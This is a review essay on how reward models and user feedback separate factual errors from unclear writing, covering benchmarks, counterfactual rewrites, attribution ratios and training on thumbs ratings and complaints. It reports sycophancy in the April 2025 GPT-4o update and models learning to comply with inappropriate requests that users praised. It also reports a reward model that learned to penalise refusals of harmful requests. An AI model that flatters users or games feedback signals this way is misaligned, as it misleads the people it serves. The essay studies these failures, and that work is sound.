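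Naming a specific quality accounts for perhaps half of the 16-point improvement on hard pairs. The model trained only on yes-or-no judgments of helpfulness already gained 8 points, possibly because its labels came from cases where all three annotators agreed.

The researchers also knew that the pairs differed mainly in correctness, so they gave the model criteria such as "accuracy of facts" for chat and "correctness of answer" for maths. The result is good evidence that its accuracy score can be robust to length and formatting. But RM-Bench doesn't test the reverse, whether a clarity score can be robust to factual errors. None of its three styles is unclear, and the concise version may well be the clearest.

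More recent tests cover a wider range of styles. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs and on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for assertiveness, sentiment and sycophancy as well as length. The first three are closer to tone, but none of these tests covers tangled prose.

A reward model's separate correctness score may not measure correctness. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. On safety prompts, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, it gave the right answers clearly higher correctness scores. In maths and coding, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

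### Testing one aspect at a time

RM-Bench mostly tests correctness, so Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA built a second benchmark, PrincipleBench, to test seven aspects separately. They obtained unpublished labels for the HelpSteer3 data, in which annotators marked faults such as incorrect information, repetition and awkward phrasing or formatting. Each test pair contains one answer that satisfies a criterion and one that doesn't, and the reward model must score the satisfying answer higher.

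| Reward model | Clarity | Accuracy | All seven aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a named criterion | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | 84.4% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (older, no criterion) | 93.8% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| Given a named criterion, reasons first | 84.4% | 84.0% | 83.8% |

The PrincipleBench results don't show that either the criterion-based model or the Bradley-Terry model is better on clarity or accuracy, because the two models differ by only two pairs on each. The published percentages imply that 32 of the benchmark's 487 pairs test clarity and 94 test accuracy. The criterion-based model was right on 29 clarity pairs and 84 accuracy pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model was right on 27 and 86.

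The benchmark also includes only labels that all three annotators agreed on. Like the agreement rule in Binary Flexible Feedback, this removes errors that only one annotator spotted, and a reward model is probably more likely to miss those too. The scores therefore measure how reward models handle fairly obvious faults.

A high score on every aspect doesn't show that a model can identify which fault an answer has. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer the same single number for every criterion, so its score can't show that an answer is accurate but unclear. It still scored 84.4% on clarity and 91.5% on accuracy. This is possible because the pairs don't hold other qualities fixed, and an awkwardly phrased answer is often worse in other ways too. The older Nemotron model had the highest clarity score, yet it was right on only 43.1% of RM-Bench's hard pairs.

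A better test would compare the same two replies twice, once on accuracy and once on clarity. Of the two replies about boiling water, the true but tangled one should win on accuracy and the false but clear one on clarity. A model that gives each reply a single score must rank the same reply first both times, so it is right exactly once per pair, or 50% overall. A model that scores accuracy and clarity separately could get 100%.

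#### Why did reasoning hurt?

Reward models that reason before giving a verdict did worse on PrincipleBench than those that answer immediately, but better on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers usually build the reasoning ones from models trained on maths, coding and logic, where only correctness counts. Their reasoning may therefore focus on whether an answer is correct and overlook whether it is clear or repetitive.

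Too much attention to correctness could explain some of the results. When the criterion-based model reasoned first, its accuracy on repetition fell from 100% to 82.1%. But under this explanation, we would expect the reasoning version to do well where correctness matters most. It also did worse on the accuracy criterion, and its largest fall in any subject area was in science and maths, from 89.6% to 70.8%. This explanation doesn't obviously account for either result.

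The scoring rules explain part of the gap for other reasoning models. Those that compare two answers at once got credit only if they chose the right one in both orders, while the faster models only had to give the right answer a higher score. NVIDIA's own reasoning model scores one answer at a time, so the stricter rule didn't apply to it.

### Changing one fault at a time

The most direct way to find out what a reward model penalises is to change one feature of an answer, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score moves. For the boiling-water question, four replies cover every combination of error and unclarity:

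| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Air pressure is lower at high altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature." | "Air pressure is lower at high altitude, but water doesn't boil at a lower temperature." |
| Tangled | "It is not the case that the temperature at which, pressure being less where elevation is more, boiling occurs fails to be reduced." | "It is the case that the temperature at which, pressure being less where elevation is more, boiling occurs fails to be reduced." |

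Adding "Most people pick this up at school" to each reply produces four more with a tone fault. The eight replies form twelve pairs that differ in exactly one fault, four pairs for each fault. Testing each edit in several combinations matters because a reward model might detect the error in the clear reply but miss it in the tangled one, where the correct and incorrect versions differ only by the word "not".

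With an ordinary reward model, the average change in each group of four is the price it puts on that fault. If an error lowered the score by 1.5 points and tangled prose by 2, the model would be penalising unclarity more than falsehood. With a criterion-based model, every edit can be checked against every score. Here are some invented results:

| Edit | Change in accuracy score | Change in clarity score | Change in tone score |
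|---|---|---|---|
| Make the claim false | −3.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Tangle the sentence | −1.2 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Add the condescending sentence | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 |

This model recognises all three faults, since the largest change in each row is in the matching column. But tangling a true sentence also lowers its accuracy score by 1.2 points. If the clear, true reply scores 1.0 for accuracy, the tangled version scores −0.2. It would count as inaccurate in NVIDIA's system, where a score below zero means that the model favours "No". PrincipleBench could miss this problem, because a false reply would still score lower.

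Even these edits change the length of the reply. The tangled true reply has 23 words and the clear one has 14, so a lower score for the tangled reply could partly reflect its length. The condescending sentence adds seven words. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead, such as "This also applies to ordinary tap water", would show how much of the change in score comes from the extra words alone.

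### When rewrites change too much

Writing thousands of such replies by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models do it. These models often change more than they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever feature it was supposed to change.

When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it may also change others that affect the reward. One demonstration used film reviews and a feature that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. A review that began with "It" and was full of typos received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, but the typos caused the difference.

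Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice and ignore the original. For an answer *y* that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where *R* is the reward, Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite of *y* without the feature, and the outer Re(…, 1) puts the feature back. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with "It" again, the typos stayed fixed and the reward was still −5.6. The estimated effect is then −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, as it should be. Averaging over many answers gives the feature's average effect on the reward.

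In the full experiment, Reber and colleagues added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. Estimates based on one rewrite, or on a simple comparison of averages, became increasingly wrong, while those based on two rewrites stayed close to zero.

In popular reward models, the method found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. This seems to conflict with RM-Bench, where one of the same models, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, fell from 86.5% on easy pairs to 43.3% on hard ones. The two results may be compatible, because RM-Bench's answer styles differ in more than length. They also differ in formatting, and the concise answers are summaries that leave information out.

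Rewriting twice works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward does not depend on the feature being studied. Both assumptions are doubtful for unclarity. A model asked to clarify an unclear reply may add an example or explain a term, while making a clear reply unclear calls for neither. With factual errors, a model that corrects "212 °F" to "198 °F" may write "150 °F" when asked to make the reply false again, which is a much more obvious mistake.

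#### Holding the facts fixed

In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) generate new abstracts instead of editing a finished text. They extract the methods and results from a machine-learning paper and have a language model write 30 abstracts from them, each in the style of a different persona, such as a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" or the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Each abstract is within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o then judges which of two abstracts makes stronger claims, and a Bradley-Terry model converts these judgments into scores for rhetorical strength. The original abstract gets its score by comparison with the 30 versions.

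People with computer science degrees compared 69 of the same pairs, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 88.4%. Across 8,485 conference submissions, rhetorical strength predicted citations but had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings (−0.015). The near-zero correlation with ratings is some evidence that the measure captures something other than a paper's quality.

Developers could use the same design to test a reward model. They would write the same facts about boiling water in 30 styles, from hesitant to grand, so any differences in the accuracy scores it gave would have to come from the style. This check would be useful because crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confident answers.

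The method still depends on the personas keeping to the facts. An abstract that makes stronger claims may claim more than the results support, which is an error as well as a matter of style. Qiu and colleagues found it much harder to get cautious abstracts than bold ones from the language model, and two-thirds of the personas wrote more strongly than the human authors. If rewriting models generally drift towards confidence, their unintended changes depend on the direction of the edit, which violates the first assumption behind rewriting twice.

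#### Edits that lower other ratings

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build pairs of answers that differ only in how well they suit a particular user. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's personal criteria and another to avoid them. Annotators then rated all 5,660 answers from 1 to 5.

For questions about art and entertainment, the average rating on the personal criteria fell from 4.84 to 1.46, as intended. But the average rating for factuality also fell, from 4.94 to 4.55, and the one for helpfulness fell from 4.89 to 4.39. Both kinds of answer were good overall, as Ma and colleagues emphasise, but the edits may have made some answers less factual. Alternatively, the answers may have been equally factual, and the annotators may have given lower factuality ratings to the ones that ignored the user's needs, which would be a halo effect. We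 can't tell which explanation is right from the ratings alone, but we could by checking a sample of the answers against sources.

Gemini-3-Flash, used as a judge, also picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what people generally want. The small differences in factuality and helpfulness could also have helped the judge.

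### Training on edited answers

Edited answers can also serve as training data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrite answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. The reward model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better version marked as preferred.

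The researchers acknowledge that making an answer clearer may also change other features, such as its length, and the reward model could then learn to reward length. They therefore reuse the same pairs under an unrelated question and label them as ties. For example, the clear and tangled replies about boiling water might appear as answers to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?". Both are useless there, so the reward model should score them equally, and any preference for the shorter one counts as a mistake.

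This means nobody needs to list the misleading features in advance. On RewardBench, the method improved average accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning.

Like separate fault labels, though, the edits only help with the qualities on the language model's list. The trained reward model also still gives each answer a single score.

### The attribution ratio

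Developers can also generate many answers and look for pairs that happen to differ mainly in one quality. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this partly because editing is unreliable. It reports that the intended and actual differences overlapped by only 43% in an earlier method based on minimal edits.

They start with a criterion, have a language model write questions for which it matters, and collect 20 answers to each from several models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer from 1 to 10 twice, once on the criterion and once on overall quality without being shown the criterion. For a pair of answers, Δ_A is the gap between the criterion scores and Δ_B is the gap between the overall scores. The attribution ratio is

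$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is 1 if the gap on the criterion is at least as large as the overall gap. It is lower if the answers differ more in overall quality than on the criterion, which suggests that something else separates them. Wang and colleagues at Tencent discard pairs with a ratio below 0.6.

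In one of their medical examples, the question is which drug for high triglycerides, a blood fat, carries no risk of muscle damage. The correct answer names omega-3 fatty acids, and a fluent but wrong answer names fenofibrate. The correct answer scores 9 on the criterion and the wrong one scores 1, but their overall scores are 8 and 6. The ratio is 8 divided by 8, or 1, so the pair stays. The example also shows that a well-written error can lose little in the overall score.

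With accuracy as the criterion and invented scores, pairs of boiling-water replies might turn out like this:

| Winner | Loser | Accuracy gap Δ_A | Overall gap Δ_B | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, true | Clear, false | 8 − 2 = 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 1 | Kept |
| Clear, true | Tangled, slightly inaccurate | 8 − 6 = 2 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 0.5 | Discarded |
| Clear, true | Tangled, false | 8 − 2 = 6 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 1 | Kept |
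| Tangled, true | Clear, false | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | – | Discarded |

The first two outcomes are what one would want. The first pair differs only in accuracy, and the second mostly in clarity.

The third pair differs in both, yet its ratio is also 1. If the criterion were clarity and the clarity scores were 9 and 2, the ratio would again be 1, so the same pair would count as an example of either fault. The method then ranks pairs by the ratio multiplied by the overall gap. The third pair gets 5 and the first gets 3, so the mixed pair ranks above the clean one.

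The fourth pair best separates error from unclarity because one answer is clear but wrong and the other is correct but unclear. The method discards this pair because the winner on the criterion must also have the higher overall score. This rule is meant to avoid rewarding answers that meet the criterion but are worse overall. But when the overall judge prefers the clear but wrong answer, the rule removes the comparison that would teach a model to prefer the correct one.

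Wang and colleagues at Tencent use the ratio only to rank pairs, not as the share of a preference that the criterion explains. It seems to help with ranking. They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 20,000 of their pairs, and it scored 35.0% on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 32.3% after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs. Dropping the ratio reduced the score to 31.3%. On a legal benchmark, dropping it made less difference (47.9 against 46.7). Each result comes from a single training run, and neither benchmark measures whether a model can distinguish errors from unclear writing.

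Both sets of scores also come from the same language model. If smooth prose raises its accuracy scores as well as its overall scores, the two gaps will grow together, and the ratio will stay close to 1 for a pair that really differs in style. Replacing the overall judge with three other models on 50 pairs produced similar rankings, but those models may also score smooth prose higher, so this doesn't rule out the problem.

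## What happens when models learn from ordinary users' thumbs-downs?

Models often get better when they learn from ordinary users' reactions. They can also learn to flatter people, to answer requests they should refuse, or to repeat failures that a polite user thanked them for. The feedback can come from thumbs ratings or from the complaints users type in their next message. The methods tested so far have no separate label for unclear writing, so complaints about it either get mixed in with other complaints or drop out of the data.

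### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the sycophancy worse.

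A small example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a user insists that water boils at 212 °F everywhere. One reply corrects the user and another agrees. The primary signal prefers the correction by 1 point, the thumbs signal prefers the agreement by 2 points, and the total reward is the primary score plus *w* times the thumbs score. The correction wins as long as *w* is below 0.5. Above that the flattering reply wins, although the primary signal hasn't changed at all. (The numbers are invented, since OpenAI doesn't give its weights.)

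Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial was likely to miss the same problem that the training signal missed. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

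In this episode, users may well have given thumbs-downs because they disliked being contradicted, and training may have treated those ratings as signs of bad answers, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI made several changes at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. The model could also have learned to flatter from thumbs-ups on pleasant answers alone. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the thumbs signal and one without, would show how much the signal mattered. It wouldn't show anything about unclear writing, which OpenAI's account doesn't mention.

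### Who clicks, and what they dislike

Users rarely rate answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Users' ordinary messages contained more feedback. The researchers had a language model rate the sentiment of each message, and it rated about 7% as negative and 1% as positive. Its ratings matched human labels in 75% of the cases they checked. At first, the model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers added a step to remove them.

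Nam and colleagues warn that sentiment reflects what users perceive, which may be mistaken. A user may be frustrated by a correct response they don't understand, or happy with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. A model trained on these reactions would learn to avoid the correct response and repeat the wrong one.

When few users rate responses, it is also risky to assume that those who do are typical. Suppose one group of users sees an error and an equally large group sees a tangled sentence, and 2% of the first group click thumbs-down but only 0.5% of the second do, because most just ask again. The company will then receive four complaints about errors for each one about unclarity, however many ratings it collects.

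The paper-review tool mentioned earlier had a higher rate of feedback, with votes on 690 of 27,587 comments (2.5%). Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* gives these likely reasons for the dislikes, as sorted by a language model:

| Likely reason | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (the problem wasn't there) | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct point that the author dismissed | 63 | 22.3% |
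| Trivial nitpick | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| Garbled text from file conversion | 18 | 6.4% |
| Reason unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

The dismissed points and the nitpicks make up 40% of the disliked comments, and the model labeled both kinds valid. If the developers trained the tool to avoid whatever users disliked, it would also make fewer of these comments. It would be good to lose the nitpicks, but not the comments that point out a real mistake the author didn't want to hear about. The researchers do note that some of the dismissed points were minor.

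The list has no category for comments that were rude or hard to follow. The language model had to compare each comment with the paper and put it in exactly one category, so it would probably have counted a correct but badly written comment as a correct point that the author dismissed. "Reason unclear" means only that the model couldn't classify the dislike.

Many companies already ask users why they gave a thumbs-down, with menus like those Frik and colleagues examined. But OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not users' reasons. Menus also help only when users fill them in, and the reasons users give may not be their real ones.

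### Complaints in the next message

People who never touch the thumbs buttons often complain in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such complaints in two large collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and more than half contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

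They sorted negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, pointing out that something is wrong, pointing it out and explaining how to correct it, and asking for clarification. Despite its name, the last type covers requests for information that the answer left out, not signs that the answer was unclear. Someone confused by an answer might rephrase the question or say that something was wrong, but either message could equally follow a factual error.

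Finding the feedback automatically was hard. In these conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise could learn to go along with such requests.

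Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps. For each disliked answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one from the original question alone and one from the question, the disliked answer and the complaint. For the LMSYS conversations, a reward model rated the second replacement higher 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

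They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on such replacements. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. It lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. One of their explanations is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

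KTO, which uses only whether feedback was good or bad, gave mixed results. One model's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS conversations and to 24.3 after training on WildChat. The other model improved a lot with WildChat and hardly at all with LMSYS. Training on GPT-4o-mini's new answers to randomly chosen questions did better than KTO every time.

### Repairing planted faults

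Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that the evaluations are at fault. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly on coding, maths and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each, so that they would know exactly what was wrong with every version. One reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number for a wrong one, and one inverted a piece of logic.

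Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of help. These are the shares of faults they fixed:

| Feedback | Example | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 86% |
| That a problem existed | "Nope." | 60% | 90% |
| What the problem was | "I think you mixed up cause and effect." | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | "You put < instead of >" | 81% | 96% |

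For the smaller model, full feedback added about 32 percentage points. About a third of that gain came from learning that there was a problem, a fifth from learning what it was, and almost half from learning how to fix it. The split is approximate because the two middle rows come from a smaller sample. The paper's text also gives slightly lower figures for the smaller model, 43% without feedback and 78% with full feedback.

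The second row probably overstates the value of a bare thumbs-down. Messages such as "Wrong" and "Incomplete" indicate that the content is at fault, whereas a thumbs-down doesn't. Every planted fault was in the content, so revising for a factual or logical problem was always the right response. With real thumbs-downs, a model that did this would sometimes rewrite a true claim that only needed a clearer sentence.

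Even here, telling the model only that an answer was "wrong" didn't always help. When an answer had cause and effect reversed, this feedback lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 85% to 80%, although with about 100 answers of each kind, the drop could be due to chance.

#### Why judges missed the repairs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next had an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare revisions with and without full feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge preferred the revisions without feedback, 38% to 27%, and the rest were ties. Some of these verdicts may be fair, because both revisions often fixed the fault and the one without feedback may have been better in other ways.

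The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the feedback led to a fix and the other revision still contained the fault. The judge picked the fixed answer 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B. Yet when it compared the faulty answers with the originals, which differed only in the planted fault, it picked the original at least 97% of the time. The judge could detect these faults when nothing else differed, but it often missed them once a model had rewritten the whole answer. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, which seems to have made the judge miss the faults.

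The judge also tended to miss faults that models couldn't fix by themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on questions where it had repaired its own answer without help, and 72% of the time where it had needed feedback. If models miss the same faults, an LLM judge is least able to recognise the value of a user's complaint in the cases where that complaint is most useful.

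This is a good reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' comparison of replacement answers, especially as the reward model they used was among those that did badly on RM-Bench's hard pairs. But the two experiments also differ in their starting points. In the earlier one, the replacement made without feedback was a new answer, while the one made with feedback started from a weak model's rejected answer, which might have made it worse. In the newer experiment, both revisions started from the same faulty answer, so the starting point couldn't put one at a disadvantage.

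The results on real conversations are also less certain. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B and from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash. But a language model judged which complaints had been resolved, and its agreement with a human check was weak (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults). The researchers had also filtered out complaints they considered subjective, such as "I don't like your tone" and "Make it shorter". The filter kept reports of factual errors, logical flaws, safety issues and missing information, so it may well have removed complaints about confusing explanations.

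### Learning from disliked passages

Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to also help with training, but they tested only repairs. The Qwen Team trained on real feedback. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the team divided records of people working with a coding agent into spans. Each span covers the agent's work on one request and has a positive, neutral or negative label.

The simplest method is to imitate all the spans but give the negative ones less weight. Giving them a weight of 0.8 worked best, with an average score of 44.4% on three coding benchmarks. Treating all spans equally scored 41.8%, and ignoring the negative spans scored only 37.2%, so disliked work evidently still contains a lot worth learning.

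The team had more success with a version of KTO that makes positive spans more probable and negative ones less probable, while imitating the neutral ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. On the tasks the agent still failed, an AI judge scored it 14% higher than the ordinary model for avoiding execution errors and 26% higher for communication.

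A single good-or-bad label can improve accuracy and communication together, even if the model doesn't learn whether errors or poor explanation caused each negative label. If disliked work was often both buggy and badly explained, training the model away from it would improve both, and the method would have difficulty only with work that was correct but badly explained.

### Turning messages into scores

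In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on WildChat conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted each message into one of five levels:

1. Rejection, such as "This is wrong" or "You didn't answer my question".
2. Correction, such as "You calculated the last step wrong".
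3. Neutral or unclear, such as "Okay, next question".
4. Positive engagement, such as a follow-up that calls the answer helpful.
5. Clear satisfaction, such as "Thanks, this solves it".

The researchers dropped most of the third level and renumbered the rest from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 examples. The reward model learns the probability that the label *y* for an answer exceeds each level *k*, and its score is

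$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

This is the average label the model expects. If it gives the four labels probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, the score is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.3.

The levels measure how displeased a user seems, not why. Suppose one person reads the false reply about boiling water and writes, "You got that wrong, it boils at a lower temperature up here." That is a correction, so it gets a 2. Another person reads the true but unclear reply and writes, "I can't make any sense of this." That sounds more like a rejection, which gets a 1. The reward model would learn to score the true reply below the false one, because people who spot an error can say what it is, while confused people can often say only that they are unhappy.

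#### When the message is unclear

Peng and colleagues tell the labelling model to treat a message as neutral unless it contains strong evidence, but they also allow it to judge the answer's quality when the message is unclear. It may then label a high-quality answer as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection, though the user expressed neither view. A false answer that gpt-oss-120b rated as high-quality could therefore get a positive label. It isn't clear how many labels were assigned this way.

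The researchers also relabelled 12,310 neutral messages as positive because they were close in topic and time to a message with positive feedback. They checked 20 examples, and 90% supported the relabelling.

The larger version of the finished reward model was right on 69.7% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the false answer has the more elaborate style. The best conventional reward model in the comparison was right on 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users penalize answers that are long but wrong. That is plausible, but gpt-oss-120b's own judgments of quality may explain some of the result.

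#### What 572 misread complaints did

A reward model can misread why users are unhappy. In one experiment, some users had complained because the chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to look for these cases and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data.

Without this correction, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had apparently learned that refusing is bad whatever the request, because users complained about both correct and unnecessary refusals.

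The size of the effect may partly be due to chance, because accuracy on refusals also fell to 68.3% when the researchers left out an unrelated step that relabels neutral messages. Still, a few hundred misread complaints seem to have had a large effect. Nobody has corrected for complaints about true but unclear answers, which could have a similar effect if they cluster on one kind of answer, such as explanations that need technical terms.

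### Waiting for a clear verdict

Learning from unclear reactions can also quickly ruin a model. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with small models that worked during a simulated day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In the main experiments, the model had to buy products that a simulated shopper asked for.

A second small model used the shopper's reaction to score the first model's attempt as 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong), 0 (wrong) or null. It was given the shopper's request but not what the first model had done. An attempt that scored 100 or 80 became a training example. A score of 20 or 0 led to a second attempt, which became an example if the shopper seemed satisfied. Attempts scored null were not used for training.

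Kongsilp built three versions of this reader. The first learned from nearly 40,000 of Peng and colleagues' labels, plus some silent or noncommittal reactions. In a test, it gave "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" a score of 100, although the shopper had given up. The second version, trained on a larger model's judgments, often made the same mistake. In three of its five runs, the shopping model trained on between one and three failed conversations that had ended politely on the first night. Its test score fell to 3 or less out of 100 the next day and never recovered.

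In the third version, the reader first decides whether the reaction contains a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. The reader goes on to choose a score only if at least 80% confident that there is a clear verdict, and needs 70% confidence in the score itself.

On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader classified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. In four of five runs, the shopping model scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 it reached when it learned from the true outcomes. The fifth run collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four, which were learning from only about two examples a day, had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, and Kongsilp does not establish why.

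The improvement on recorded reactions is less impressive because Kongsilp built the third version to fix this failure and included an almost identical example of a shopper politely giving up in its labelling guide. All the shoppers were also simulated. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase, so the results may not apply to the subtler skill of writing a good answer.

"Clear" here describes the shopper's reaction rather than the answer. A reader like this would probably give a null to someone who wrote "Sorry, I don't follow", since that person hasn't said whether the answer was right. The model then wouldn't mistake confusion for an error, but it also wouldn't learn anything about explaining things better. WildReward would probably treat a more frustrated version of the same message as a rejection, so the model would learn to treat the user's confusion as an error.

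### Thanks for a failure

Reading users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users don't know what happened. Kongsilp also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the customer can't see whether the agent has changed a booking or an order. Customers often thanked the agent sincerely after it failed. The reader correctly took this as approval, and 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

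Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger of the two models completed fell from 23% to 4%. The customers' feedback doesn't explain the whole drop, because the same model also fell to 13% when it learned only from real successes, perhaps because most of those successes came from one kind of task. With three runs of each, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

The customer in this experiment is much like someone who asks a chatbot about boiling water without knowing the answer. Thanks from such a person is weak evidence that the reply was true, but better evidence that it was understandable and polite, because readers can judge those qualities without checking a source. Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only when the user could have checked the result. For chatbots, this suggests relying on users more for clarity and tone than for facts, yet Don-Yehiya and colleagues'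 filter discards complaints about tone and keeps those about facts.
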